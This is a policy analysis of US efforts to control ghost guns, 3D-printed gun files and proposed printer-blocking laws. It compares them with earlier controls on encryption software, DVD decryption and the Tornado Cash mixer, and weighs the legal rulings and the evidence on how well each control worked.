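The federal rule's effect would be difficult to study because the rule took effect in every state at once, in August 2022, leaving no unaffected state for comparison. Researchers could compare states that had restricted kits well before that date with states that had not. The rule should have changed little in the first group and much more in the second. California would fit poorly in either group because its own ban had been in force for only two months by then.

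It is even harder to establish whether fewer people were shot as a result, because murders fell steeply across the country in 2023 and 2024 and ghost guns were a small share of crime guns in most places. California was also funding community programmes to interrupt cycles of violence, which *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (Governor of California, 2026) presents as a continuing part of the state's strategy. Christian Heyne of Brady, a group that campaigns against gun violence, argued to The Trace that cutting the supply of untraceable guns must help, given who seeks them out. That is a reasonable expectation, but counts of recovered guns cannot confirm it.

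### The rule in court

Gun-rights groups and companies in the trade challenged the rule from the start. In June 2023, Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, struck down the entire rule, and an appeals court largely agreed that November (Reason, *Gun Hobbyists (and Liberty) Win Big in Court*). The Supreme Court let ATF enforce the rule while the case continued, so O'Connor's decision did not bring back the open sale of kits.

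On 26 March 2025 the Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* that the 1968 Act gave ATF power to regulate at least some kits and unfinished frames. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, reasoned that people call an unfinished manuscript a novel and a boxed IKEA kit a table, so they might well call Polymer80's product a frame. The opinion included photographs of that product beside a finished frame. They differed mainly by a few plastic tabs that a novice could remove in minutes.

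The majority held only that the Act covers "some" kits and unfinished frames, which left open whether it covers less complete products. The Court also did not consider whether the rule was constitutional, and Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, took that question back to O'Connor.

O'Connor ruled in their favour on 17 August 2026 in *Defense Distributed v. Blanche* (Clements, 2026, *Federal judge strikes down Biden-era 'ghost gun' restrictions*). He found that the rule violated the Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms. Supreme Court precedent requires the government to show that a restriction on guns fits the country's historical tradition. Government lawyers pointed to colonial laws on testing gun barrels and storing gunpowder. O'Connor replied that those laws dealt with defective products and accidental explosions, whereas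 ATF wanted to help police trace guns and to stop people barred from having guns from getting them. He added that people in early America commonly made their own guns.

He also held that the rule was too vague to satisfy the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. He reasoned that because the rule had eight factors and no fixed threshold, people had to guess when a piece of metal or plastic became a firearm, and ATF had too much freedom to decide. But he sided with the government on three claims about how the agency had made the rule, according to The Firearm Blog's *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional*.

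Much of the constitutional dispute depends on how one describes the burden. O'Connor saw a restriction on the parts that people need to make and repair their own guns. Eric Tirschwell of Everytown Law saw only a background check requirement, and told Reuters that nobody has a constitutional right to buy an untraceable kit without passing a check. The rule let eligible buyers finish a gun at home, which favours Tirschwell's description. But a builder who objects to any record of the gun would consider a serial number a real burden.

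The ruling is narrower than its reasoning might suggest. O'Connor barred the government from enforcing the disputed provisions against Defense Distributed and against current or future members of the Second Amendment Foundation. His order covers only Defense Distributed's 80% frames for the M1911 pistol, its G80 build kit, an unfinished receiver and a grip module. Other companies' products remain under the federal rule, and state laws on kits still apply. But one exempt company could supply a large market if it has the capacity, and limiting the order to members may exclude few people if anyone can join.

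Everytown expected the Justice Department to appeal, since the Trump administration had defended the rule in court. Gun Owners of America, a gun-rights group, urged the department not to. On 9 September the gun-rights lawyer Stephen Halbrook still spoke of an appeals court decision as a future possibility (quoted in Knighton, 2026, *Frame and Receiver Ruling May Have Ramifications Beyond 'Ghost Guns'*). He thought the ruling could lead courts to read "readily" more strictly wherever it appears in gun laws. The 1968 Act uses the word in its definition of a firearm, so an appeal could affect more than ATF's rule.

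California and Giffords had challenged the rule for the opposite reason, arguing that ATF should not have exempted AR-15 receivers sold without tools. A district judge agreed in February 2024 that the agency's position was arbitrary. On 21 August 2026, four days after O'Connor's decision, a federal appeals court in San Francisco reversed that ruling 3-0. It found that California and Giffords had not shown that the exemption harmed them, since most of the alleged harm predated the rule and the rest depended on guesses about what wrongdoers would do.

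The exemption therefore stands, but the judges ended the case without deciding whether ATF was right to grant it. Together, the exemption and O'Connor's order could give researchers the comparison they have lacked. If unnumbered kits return to the market, ghost gun recoveries should rise more in states that rely on the federal rule than in states with their own restrictions on kits.

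## Can governments stop gun files from spreading or make printers refuse them?

Rules on kit sellers hardly affect a person who prints a pistol frame at home, on a machine that can cost as little as $200, according to The Trace. Governments have therefore tried to intervene earlier, first by restricting publication of the design files and more recently by requiring printers to block gun parts. The publication restrictions have not kept the files off the internet. The printer laws have not taken effect yet, and would probably stop inexperienced users more often than determined ones.

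### Defense Distributed and the State Department

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, Cody Wilson's Texas company, published the files for the first gun that people could print almost entirely in plastic. The pistol fired one shot at a time and broke after a few, so Everytown's *Printing Violence* (2025) describes it as more of a theoretical threat than a practical one. Wilson had a political aim, and said at the time that the technology would "break gun control".

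Within days the State Department told Defense Distributed to take the files down. The department controlled exports of weapons and technical data about them, and it thought posting a file where foreigners could download it might count as exporting it without a licence. The company complied, but by then people had downloaded the files more than 100,000 times, according to the technology site TweakTown. Some hosts deleted their copies, but other copies remained on torrent sites, whose users send files directly to one another. An American intelligence bulletin predicted that even with a new law, the files would be as hard to control as pirated music and films.

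The State Department kept Defense Distributed from reposting the files for five years. The company and the Second Amendment Foundation sued in 2015, arguing among other things that the restriction violated their freedom of speech. The courts refused to suspend the restriction while the case continued. In June 2018, the Trump administration settled. It agreed to let the company publish the files, to pay nearly $40,000 of its legal costs and to seek a permanent change in the export rules.

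Defense Distributed put the files back online on 27 July 2018. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued three days later, and on 31 July Robert Lasnik, a federal judge in Seattle, blocked the arrangement. His order concerned publication on the internet, so the company stopped offering free downloads, but within a month it was selling the files to American customers and mailing them on USB drives. In 2019 Lasnik ruled that the government had acted unlawfully because it had dropped its earlier national security concerns without properly explaining why.

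The administration tried another approach in January 2020, moving most civilian firearms and their technical data from the State Department's export controls to the Commerce Department's more lenient ones. Commerce's rules normally don't cover published information, but the department made an exception for files posted online that a printer or milling machine can use directly to make a gun, frame or receiver. Those files remain controlled.

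The states sued again, and a second Seattle judge blocked the transfer of the files in March 2020. An appeals court lifted that order by two votes to one in April 2021, because Congress had barred courts from reviewing this kind of decision. Commerce kept control of the files that matter most, those ready to print, although the states had feared that the transfer would end restrictions on the files.

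### What the rules on files have achieved

Under the Commerce rule, uploading a printable gun file to a site that people abroad can easily use is a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years, according to Everytown. But the rule covers exports, so it does not stop one American from giving the file to another. Some sites ask users to declare that they live in the United States and then let them download.

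Three states restrict the distribution of gun files. Delaware and New Jersey make it a crime to distribute them within the state, while California lets government lawyers sue distributors for civil penalties. States can enforce these laws much more easily against a company with a known name and address than against someone who uploads files anonymously from another country. Even against a company, enforcement can be slow. After Defense Distributed challenged New Jersey's law, courts in Texas and New Jersey spent years disputing which of them should hear the case.

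Everytown cites a 2023 study by the forensic scientist Stefan Schaufelbühl and colleagues, who found more than 1,000 different designs at 2,100 places on the open internet, including mainstream file-sharing services. The number of new designs dipped in 2017 and 2018, picked up from 2019 and surged in 2021 and 2022. Much of the surge came after the Commerce rule took effect. The rule cannot have been much of a deterrent, though there might have been even more files without it.

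The designs have also improved since 2013. Hobbyists test one another's work and publish corrections, much as programmers do with open-source software, and their semi-automatic weapons now last far longer than the original pistol. The State Department had acted against one company with one crude design, but hundreds of other people were publishing better designs by the time the courts settled which department was in charge.

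The most common type of 3D-printed gun in the United States is only partly printed. The maker prints the frame, the part on which Congress based its controls, and buys the barrel, slide and other parts, which federal law does not regulate. In countries that also regulate barrels and slides, designers have turned to guns that need no commercial gun parts.

### Printed guns in crime

The Trace reported in early 2025 that printed guns turn up at crime scenes much less often than guns made from kits. Printed guns have still figured in some notorious cases. Police say the gun used to kill UnitedHealthcare chief executive Brian Thompson in December 2024 was probably printed.

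The best-known attempt to count printed-gun cases is a second study by Schaufelbühl and colleagues, published in 2024. They collected news and police reports from around the world and found 186 cases between mid-2014 and August 2023 in which police had encountered printed guns, 110 of them in North America. There were 13 times as many cases in 2020–2022 as in the previous three years. The researchers found only eight cases in which somebody had fired the gun. Schaufelbühl told The Trace that criminal use was still "rather rare" compared with ordinary firearms, though he expected it to grow.

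These numbers are poor evidence of the total. The study excludes any printed gun that no journalist or press officer mentioned, and more media interest after 2020 could explain part of the increase. One case may also involve many weapons. In 2024, police in New York State seized more than 100 printed guns from one man, who helped run a large online platform for gun designs. The proportion fired is also uncertain, because police who find only bullets and casings may not know the gun was printed.

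ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026) points out that the federal count of suspected ghost guns does not show how many were printed. The Justice Department's inspector general had asked ATF in December 2021 to track printed guns better. Without a separate count, no one can say how far criminals have moved from kits to printers since kits became harder to buy. Everytown believes this shift is under way, and the timing fits, but printers also became cheaper and designs better in the same years.

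Conversion devices, which make a semi-automatic weapon fire automatically, may be the more urgent problem. Federal law already bans nearly all private possession of them, but a person can print one at home and fit it to an ordinary factory pistol. One popular site claims more than 11,000 downloads of a single design, according to Everytown. That figure does not show how many people made the device, since some only collect files and others pass on uncounted copies. The doubling of police recoveries in 2023 is also hard to interpret, because the count combines printed and metal devices.

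### The New York and California laws

A rule on printers would apply to companies that sell physical goods, and those companies are easier to police than anonymous uploaders or people working at home. Everytown concedes that state bans on printing guns are "exceedingly difficult to enforce" because people print them in private.

New York's governor signed the first such law on 27 May 2026 as part of a budget bill. The bill passed the Assembly 93 to 47 and the Senate 39 to 22, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). It also created new crimes for using a printer to make ghost guns and gun components.

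Once the printer rule takes effect, nobody may sell or deliver a 3D printer in New York unless it has "blocking technology". The printer must not start a job until software has checked the file and found that it would not produce a gun or an illegal gun part. The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) defines 3D printers to include computer-controlled machines that cut material away. Defense Distributed now sells one such machine, a desktop mill for making metal frames. Gunsmiths with both state and federal licences may buy an unblocked machine if the attorney general approves.

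New York has left the technical questions to a working group of experts in printing, artificial intelligence, firearms, consumer safety and other fields. The state has 90 days to convene the group, which then has a year to recommend minimum standards, including how accurate the software must be and how well it must resist tampering. Officials then have nine months to write the rules, and the sales ban begins a year after that. If each stage takes its full time, the ban will start around May 2029. But if the group decides that blocking is not technologically feasible, the state need not issue any rules until the group decides otherwise.

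California's law, AB 2047, is weaker. The bill the Assembly passed set fixed dates, with a sales ban from December 2029 in one version, and made it a crime to disable the blocking software to make guns. Legislators removed the dates and the criminal provision before Governor Newsom signed the bill on 26 September 2026. The sales rule now depends on ASTM International, a private body that publishes technical standards for industry.

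From July 2027 at the latest, California's Department of Justice must check every quarter whether ASTM has published a standard for technology that blocks gun printing. If it has, the department has 24 months to issue guidance or regulations, and printers sold in the state will have to meet the standard. If ASTM has published nothing by 1 July 2029, the department may stop checking, according to the bill summary in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026). A standard published just before that date might not lead to state rules until 2031. Printers that people already own are exempt (Morales, *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law*, 2026).

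Kerry Stevenson, who runs the 3D-printing news site Fabbaloo, argues in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* (2026) that the amendment has left the law without any effect, because reliable detection is impossible and ASTM will therefore never publish a standard. That is too confident. A standard could require a modest success rate against known designs. California Legislature staff said that under an earlier version of the bill, the state would set acceptable error rates and would not demand perfect detection. The greater obstacle may be that ASTM's members include the industries its standards affect, so printer makers could keep California's rule from ever applying to them by not agreeing on a standard.

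### How a printer would recognise a gun part

A 3D print begins as a digital model of an object's surface. A program called a slicer divides the model into thin layers and turns them into a list of movements for the printer. Blocking software could examine either the model or the list of movements before printing starts.

The simplest check would look for an exact match between the file and a list of known gun files. It would seldom stop a lawful job, but almost any change to the file would defeat it. The New York and California proposals would therefore have the software look for resemblance as well. It would measure a part's shape, dimensions and structural features, compare them with a library of gun parts, and refuse any job that came too close to a match. Solomon Diamond, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College, compared the idea to a phone app that identifies a tree from a photograph.

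New York has authorised its criminal justice agency to build a library of gun designs from gun files and scans of seized weapons, and to share it with printer makers and software developers. The library would need good security, since a leak would release a large, organised collection to the public.

Companies already sell similar technology. A manager at Physna, an Ohio company that develops geometric search, told the Associated Press that the technology was "ready to be applied to this problem", though Physna stands to gain from a mandate. Print&Go, a Spanish firm that makes software for managing multiple printers, introduced an optional blocking program in November 2024. It checks each job against known gun designs and uses AI to recognise the shapes of common parts. The firm's founder told The Trace that schools need it because a few teachers cannot watch every student's print. A school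 controls its printers and wants the block to work, but a person printing guns at home would have to choose to keep it on.

Published evidence is limited. In *C3PO*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2018) trained image-recognition software to identify guns from the printer's instructions and, separately, from simulated camera views of a half-finished print. They reported promising results, but the 62,200 images in the first test came from only 22 objects, turned to different angles and sorted into ten categories such as pistol, toy gun and cup. With about two designs in each category, the test could show little about how the software would handle a gun part it had never seen. Image recognition has improved greatly since 2018, but a regulator would still need to test it on new and deliberately altered designs.

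False alarms would be a problem even for an accurate system, because gun parts are presumably a tiny fraction of what people print. Suppose that people in one state send a million jobs to their printers, and that ten are gun parts. The software detects 95% of gun parts and wrongly stops 1% of everything else. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic shows the difficulty:

- Of the ten gun parts, the software stops 9 or 10.
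- Of the 999,990 lawful jobs, it stops about 10,000.

Fewer than one in a thousand of the blocked jobs would then be a gun part. If engineers cut the false alarm rate to 0.01%, the software would stop about 100 lawful jobs, and roughly one in 11 or 12 blocked jobs would be a gun part. Regulators should therefore give at least as much weight to false alarms as to the detection rate vendors are likely to advertise.

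The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. A user who can quickly appeal, or choose from a list of approved designs, loses a few minutes. A small manufacturer whose order is late loses money, and an automatic report to the police would be far worse. The 95% figure also wouldn't hold for everybody. It might be right for a teenager who downloads a popular design and prints it unchanged, but much too high for someone who alters the part until the software accepts it.

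### The comparison with banknotes

Supporters of printer blocking can cite colour copiers as a precedent. Many have refused to reproduce banknotes since the 1990s. In 2003 Adobe added a similar detector to its image editor Photoshop at the request of a group of central banks. The banks supplied the software, and Adobe did not know exactly how it worked. Manufacturers accepted these controls although no general law required them, and most customers never noticed them.

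Copying money is much easier to block than printing gun parts. A central bank designs the note and can add marks for machines to detect, such as the pattern of small circles on many currencies. Few note designs circulate at once, and new ones appear rarely. Counterfeiters also can't change the design, because a note that looks different won't fool anyone. A gun part only has to work, so its designer can change how it looks. Some gun parts also closely resemble lawful objects. Stevenson gives the example of a model hand drill, which looks somewhat like a gun.

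Blocking gun parts would also cost 3D-printer makers more than blocking banknotes costs copier makers. A few large companies made most colour copiers, and they received a finished detector for banknotes, a fixed target. A printer maker would have to buy or develop software to recognise a library of gun files that grows every month, then handle complaints about blocked prints. Copier makers lose few sales by blocking banknotes, because almost no customer has a good reason to copy one realistically. Printer makers could lose more, because many customers print brackets, tubes and tool handles that software could mistake for gun parts.

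Even so, banknote detection was never complete. GIMP, a free and open-source image editor, does not include the detector, and some Photoshop users quickly found ways around it. Detection still discourages people who try counterfeiting on impulse with an office copier. Its effect is hard to separate from that of watermarks, holograms and special paper, which make a copied note unconvincing even when a copier doesn't block it.

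### Who would be stopped, and at what cost?

The argument for printer blocking is that it can help without stopping everyone. Everytown describes a 14-year-old in Detroit who ran a gun-printing business at home and a 16-year-old in Des Moines charged with attempted murder after a shooting with a printed gun. Police in San Jose found 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns in an 18-year-old's bedroom. Teenagers who can use a printer may not know how to defeat its software, and some would give up. Researchers writing for GNET (2024), an academic network that studies extremism and technology, draw on a British approach called Design Against Crime, in which manufacturers build obstacles to misuse into their products.

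Governments may be able to get printers to refuse gun files by persuading the manufacturers. In July 2026 an association of American prosecutors wrote to three large ones, Bambu Lab, Creality and Flashforge, asking them to adopt blocking technology, according to Fabbaloo's *US Prosecutors Call on Bambu Lab, Creality, and Flashforge* (2026). If a handful of companies supply most home users, their cooperation could bring blocking to many new printers without every state passing a law.

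The main objection is that people will evade the rules. Bill Decker, executive chairman of the Association of 3D Printing, told the Associated Press that his group supports both states' legislation but that "it's not going to work". He said criminals would alter their designs or take their printing elsewhere. He estimated that there are over three million 3D printers worldwide, up from about 30,000 in 2012. The new rules cover sales, so the machines already in homes and workshops would remain available for years, and a New Yorker could buy an unblocked one in another state. People who resell guns for profit have the most reason to evade the rules in these ways.

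Checking print files makes privacy hard to protect. Fabbaloo's *New York's New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility* (2026) sets out two ways to check them. The printer could do it itself, but it would need more processing power and storage, which would raise its price, perhaps beyond what small manufacturers can manage. Or it could send every job to an online service. That would be cheaper for each printer, but companies would have to upload designs for unreleased products, and a printer without an internet connection might not work at all. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects that New York's law doesn't rule out the most intrusive kind of scanning. It also fears that established manufacturers will use the working group to shut out competitors and tie customers to their own software.

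The working group could partly answer this objection by requiring the check to run on the printer and forbidding the manufacturer to keep or report the files. It would then have to accept less capable software or more expensive machines. The library would also need regular updates, which a printer that never went online would miss.

Open-source printers are the most difficult case. Many hobbyists build or modify their own machines, and some replace the firmware, the software that controls the printer's movements. Anyone who can edit the firmware's source code can also remove the check. A state could make manufacturers lock their printers against other firmware, but this would also prevent lawful repairs and improvements. An earlier version of California's bill prohibited disabling the checking software, which EFF argued would in effect criminalise third-party open-source firmware, according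 to Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill*. A later version limited the offence to people who intended to make guns, and the final law dropped it. New York's working group must still recommend safeguards against circumvention, and will have to decide whether a printer that accepts its owner's own software can comply.

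## What happened when governments restricted the publication of software?

The US government used the State Department's export rules to restrict encryption programs in the 1990s, before the department used them against Defense Distributed's gun files in 2013. Strong encryption spread abroad anyway, but for years many ordinary products contained only a weak version. Two later restrictions, on a program for decrypting DVDs and a service for hiding cryptocurrency transfers, also had mixed results. Determined people could still get the code, but companies and cautious users mostly avoided it.

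### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Before the 1970s, hardly anyone outside the US government had much use for it, according to *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024). Then academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, and businesses began to want encryption. Officials at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared that they would no longer be able to read much of what they collected.

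The NSA first tried to restrain cryptography research, but failed to persuade the National Science Foundation to stop funding it. When the NSA told an engineering society that a symposium would break the arms export rules, the press portrayed the agency as harassing scientists, and Congress held hearings. From 1979, the NSA consulted academics, who came to accept a limited government review of their work.

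For the next two decades the government focused on encryption products. It classified encryption software as a munition, so companies needed approval to sell it abroad. The government generally rejected products with strong encryption unless they reserved a key for the authorities, an arrangement called key escrow.

"Strong" encryption mostly meant encryption with a long key. A key is a string of ones and zeros, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. Companies could usually export software with 40-bit keys, of which there are about 1.1 trillion. In 1995 a French researcher used about 120 workstations to find a web browser's 40-bit key by trial and error in eight days. Americans could get a version of the same browser with 128-bit keys, and no computer can try all of those.

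Software companies were easy to control because they had offices in the United States and wanted to sell abroad. But in 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. Other people put it on the internet, and it soon reached users abroad. Customs investigators looked into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence for about three years, and prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then people around the world had copies of the program, and the government could not have retrieved those copies by punishing him.

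The export rules also treated printed code differently from the same code on a disk. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Two years later, Zimmermann's company printed the code for a new version on more than 6,000 pages and exported the volumes legally. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages, corrected the errors and produced a working program. This was a lot of work, but only one group had to do it because everyone else could copy the result.

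By then the policy was losing support at home. Banks, hospitals and online shops needed secure connections, and American software firms were losing customers to foreign rivals that faced no such limits. In a 1996 report, the National Academies concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. In January 2000 the Commerce Department, which had taken over most of the controls, let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a technical review. It also let programmers publish open-source encryption code if they notified the government. In 2021 the department dropped the notification requirement for code that uses standard methods.

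### Did the encryption controls fail?

In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) reach the usual conclusion that the controls failed because knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software. That is fair if the controls were meant to keep strong encryption from hostile governments and careful criminals. Vermeer agrees that motivated users could still get it. Those users were probably the ones who worried the NSA most.

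But Vermeer also concludes that the controls very likely limited how far strong encryption spread around the world. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, so weak defaults are valuable to an agency that collects communications in bulk. A foreign customer who downloaded the export version of a browser got 40-bit keys by default, even though PGP was available free.

It is hard to say how long the delay lasted. Strong encryption would have spread slowly in the early 1990s anyway, because computers were slow, few people shopped online and a patent covered one of the main methods in the United States. But the export rules at least explain why companies withheld from foreigners the stronger versions they had already built for Americans.

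The export controls also weakened security for Americans. According to Vermeer, they slowed the use of encryption inside the United States. One likely reason is that maintaining two versions of a product costs more than selling the weaker one everywhere.

Some of the damage appeared long after the rules had gone. Engineers had written the weak "export-grade" option into the standards that browsers and websites use to agree on encryption keys, and many web servers still accepted it in 2015. That March, researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker between the browser and the website could alter their opening messages so that the website offered a 512-bit export-grade key, which is short for this type of encryption. A flawed browser would accept the key, and the attacker could break it in hours with about $100 of rented computing. Logjam, an attack disclosed that May, exploited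 the export-grade version of another method of agreeing on keys. About 8% of the million most popular websites were initially vulnerable to it.

Engineers would have had little reason to create the weak option without the export limits, although the government did not force anyone to keep it after 2000 and FREAK also depended on programming errors in browsers. Vermeer also links export limits to flaws that researchers found in 2023 in TETRA, a radio standard used by police and other emergency services. The controls probably gave American intelligence some years of easier interception, but they also left weaknesses that other people could exploit for much longer.

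### When is code speech?

Opponents of the controls also challenged them in court. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and American judges are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means requiring people to get official permission before they publish. Requiring an export licence for source code looked much like prior restraint.

The State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, publish the source code of Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, or a paper explaining it. In court, the government argued that it was regulating what the code could do, since anyone could turn it into working encryption software. A federal appeals panel in California rejected this argument in 1999, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations (Rozenshtein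 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*).

The panel limited its decision to source code and did not extend it to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. It also did not say when a program's function would outweigh its expression. The ruling has no legal force because the full court withdrew it to rehear the case. The government let Bernstein publish before the rehearing took place. Other judges have cited the panel's reasoning ever since.

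In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course. Officials had told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code without a licence, but needed one for the electronic version. The court called source code an expressive means of exchanging ideas about programming. It left the export controls in place and sent the case back for a lower court to consider the newly relaxed rules.

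The legal scholar Orin Kerr, whom Rozenshtein quotes, objected that the reasoning in *Junger* would make almost any object speech, because almost any object conveys information about itself. Handing someone a padlock may teach them more about how it works than any written description, but that does not make the padlock speech. Source code can still be speech, since programmers read and discuss it. But Kerr's objection shows that judges also need to ask whether the government is restricting the ideas in the code or the things people can do with it.

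### The DVD decryption case

Film studios scrambled the films on their DVDs and licensed the means of unscrambling them to companies that made players. In 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, helped write and publish DeCSS, a small program that unscrambled a DVD without a licence. The studios' system used 40-bit keys, the same length that the export rules had allowed, and programmers soon found flaws that made it even weaker.

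The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 American law, bans offering the public a tool for getting around this kind of protection. The studios used it to sue Eric Corley, publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, whose website had posted DeCSS. A New York judge ordered Corley to take the program down and stop linking to copies elsewhere.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that the DeCSS program was speech but still upheld the order against it. As Rozenshtein explains, the judges saw the order as a content-neutral regulation with only an incidental effect on speech. It applied to DeCSS because the program unlocked DVDs, regardless of any ideas the code expressed. The government can defend such a regulation if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not restrict speech much more than that interest requires.

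Different facts explain much of the apparent conflict between *Bernstein* and *Corley*. Bernstein needed an official's permission to publish work that other cryptographers would read. Corley was offering a tool that most visitors would run without reading, and Congress had already banned it. Lawyers can still use *Corley* to argue either side, since a judge who wanted Defense Distributed to be able to publish its gun files also cited it. The copyright law in *Corley* remains in force, and in 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected another free-speech challenge to it.

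The order against Corley did little to keep DeCSS off the internet. Supporters put up copies on many other sites and printed the code on T-shirts. VideoLAN, the French organisation that makes the VLC media player, still distributes a free library that also decrypts DVDs.

American companies were much easier to stop. In 2004 a court barred 321 Studios from selling its popular DVD-copying software, and the firm closed that year. In 2009 another court blocked RealDVD, a similar product from RealNetworks. Many versions of Linux leave out the decryption library to avoid legal trouble, so users have to find and install it separately, a small obstacle for anyone who knows what to search for. Still, the law kept DVD copying from becoming a standard feature of mainstream American software. It is harder to say how much copying the law prevented.

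### What Tornado Cash does, and whom the sanctions reached

On Ethereum, a public cryptocurrency network, anyone can see every transfer between two addresses. Tornado Cash is a program that hides the link between the sending and receiving addresses. A user pays a fixed amount, such as 1 ether (Ethereum's currency), into a shared pool and keeps a secret code. Later, the user proves mathematically to the program that they know the code for one of the deposits, without revealing which one. The program then pays 1 ether to a new address. If 1,000 people have each made one deposit and none has withdrawn it, an observer has a one in a thousand chance of guessing who is making a given withdrawal.

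Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts, code that runs on the blockchain itself. Since 2020 nobody, including the developers, has been able to change or delete them. In August 2022 the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, banned Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash. *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) put the amount laundered through it since 2019 at more than $7 billion, including over $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. Prosecutors later cited more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds, so the first figure may include a lot of lawful money.

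GitHub, the largest host of open-source software, took down the project's code. The Treasury then clarified that Americans could still copy, publish and teach it, and GitHub restored it. The sanctions therefore restricted use of the service much more than publication of the software.

The restrictions on Tornado Cash worked through the businesses its users relied on. Its main websites went offline, some cryptocurrency exchanges blocked transfers involving its addresses, and major wallet apps disabled access or displayed warnings. People could still use the contracts by typing commands (*On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy*, 2022), but this was much less convenient than visiting a website.

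The sanctions had less effect on the firms that process transfers. Ethereum groups transfers into blocks, and specialist firms called builders choose what goes into most of them. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that 12 builders assembled about 79% of blocks. Even so, a transfer needs only one willing builder. The share of blocks that included Tornado Cash transfers generally rose after the sanctions, and earlier research had estimated that the added delay was only seconds.

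Some large builders began to exclude Tornado Cash transfers in August 2023, after a court ruled in the Treasury's favour. Two builders then built more than half of the blocks that still contained them. If those two had also stopped, the service would have depended on a few smaller firms. Brownworth and colleagues inferred that the builders still including the transfers were acting on principle, because blocks with the transfers earned lower fees than others. The lower fees do suggest that money was not the reason, but some builders may just not have bothered to screen.

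### How much did use fall?

Use fell sharply. Brownworth and colleagues compared average weekly activity on Ethereum before the sanctions with activity from then until the end of 2023:

| Weekly average | Before | After | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |

*The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) reports an even larger fall, of more than 90% within a month, on Ethereum and two other networks. For Ethereum, it measures the fall from an average of over 3,800 deposits a week. That can't be the average for the whole period before the sanctions. At that rate, Tornado Cash would have passed the paper's total of 201,751 Ethereum deposits up to June 2025 in about a year, and it had been running for more than two and a half years when the Treasury acted. The 3,800 figure probably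 describes a busy period, so the Federal Reserve figures are a better guide to the average fall.

The two studies also disagree about how much money stayed in the pools, and a fuller pool hides its users better. Brownworth and colleagues found that many people withdrew at first, but that balances later rose above their earlier average in every pool except the largest, which takes deposits of 100 ether. Cristodaro and colleagues say that the Ethereum pools lost over two-thirds of their value within 18 months and that balances were still falling in 2025. However, their table fits Brownworth and colleagues' finding better. Subtracting withdrawals from deposits leaves about 148,000 ether in the pools in June 2025, compared with the earlier high of about 200,000 that they report. The people who remained could therefore still hide among many deposits, although fewer new addresses were joining.

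The sanctions were probably the main cause of the fall in use. The drop began in the week of the announcement, and the price of the project's token shows no sign that investors had expected the sanctions. A weak cryptocurrency market may have contributed, and Cristodaro and colleagues acknowledge that they had no similar, unsanctioned service for comparison. They also could not see whether users moved to other private methods. One small rival had almost no deposits before the sanctions and only slightly more in the weeks afterwards, but that is little evidence about larger or less visible alternatives.

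These figures also don't measure how many criminals left. The sanctions gave law-abiding Americans who wanted privacy a strong reason to stop using Tornado Cash, but they gave little new reason to North Korean hackers, who were already under sanctions. In the 100-ether pool, which suited people moving large sums, the value of transactions fell by an average of 16,300 ether a week. Some of that was probably criminal money, but the total could have fallen by almost three-quarters even if most of the launderers had stayed.

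### The appeals ruling and the Storm prosecution

Six Tornado Cash users, with financial backing from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, sued the Treasury and won on appeal on 26 November 2024 (Levin, McDonald and colleagues, *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions*). The sanctions law allows the government to block property, and the judges held that the unchangeable smart contracts were not property. *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025), by the American law firm Venable, explains that nobody could own the contracts, control them or keep others from using them. The appeals court rejected a lower court's comparison of the contracts to vending machines because vending machines have owners.

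The users won without a ruling that the code was speech. They won because of the wording of a law, which Congress could change, and because the developers had chosen to give up control of the contracts. The court's reasoning may not protect a service whose operators can still alter or switch off the software.

The Treasury did not appeal further, and removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on 21 March 2025. One of its founders, Roman Semenov, remained on the list, according to the DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*. Cristodaro and colleagues found no clear revival of the service by mid-June. But only three months had passed and another founder was awaiting trial, so many users may still have thought the service legally risky.

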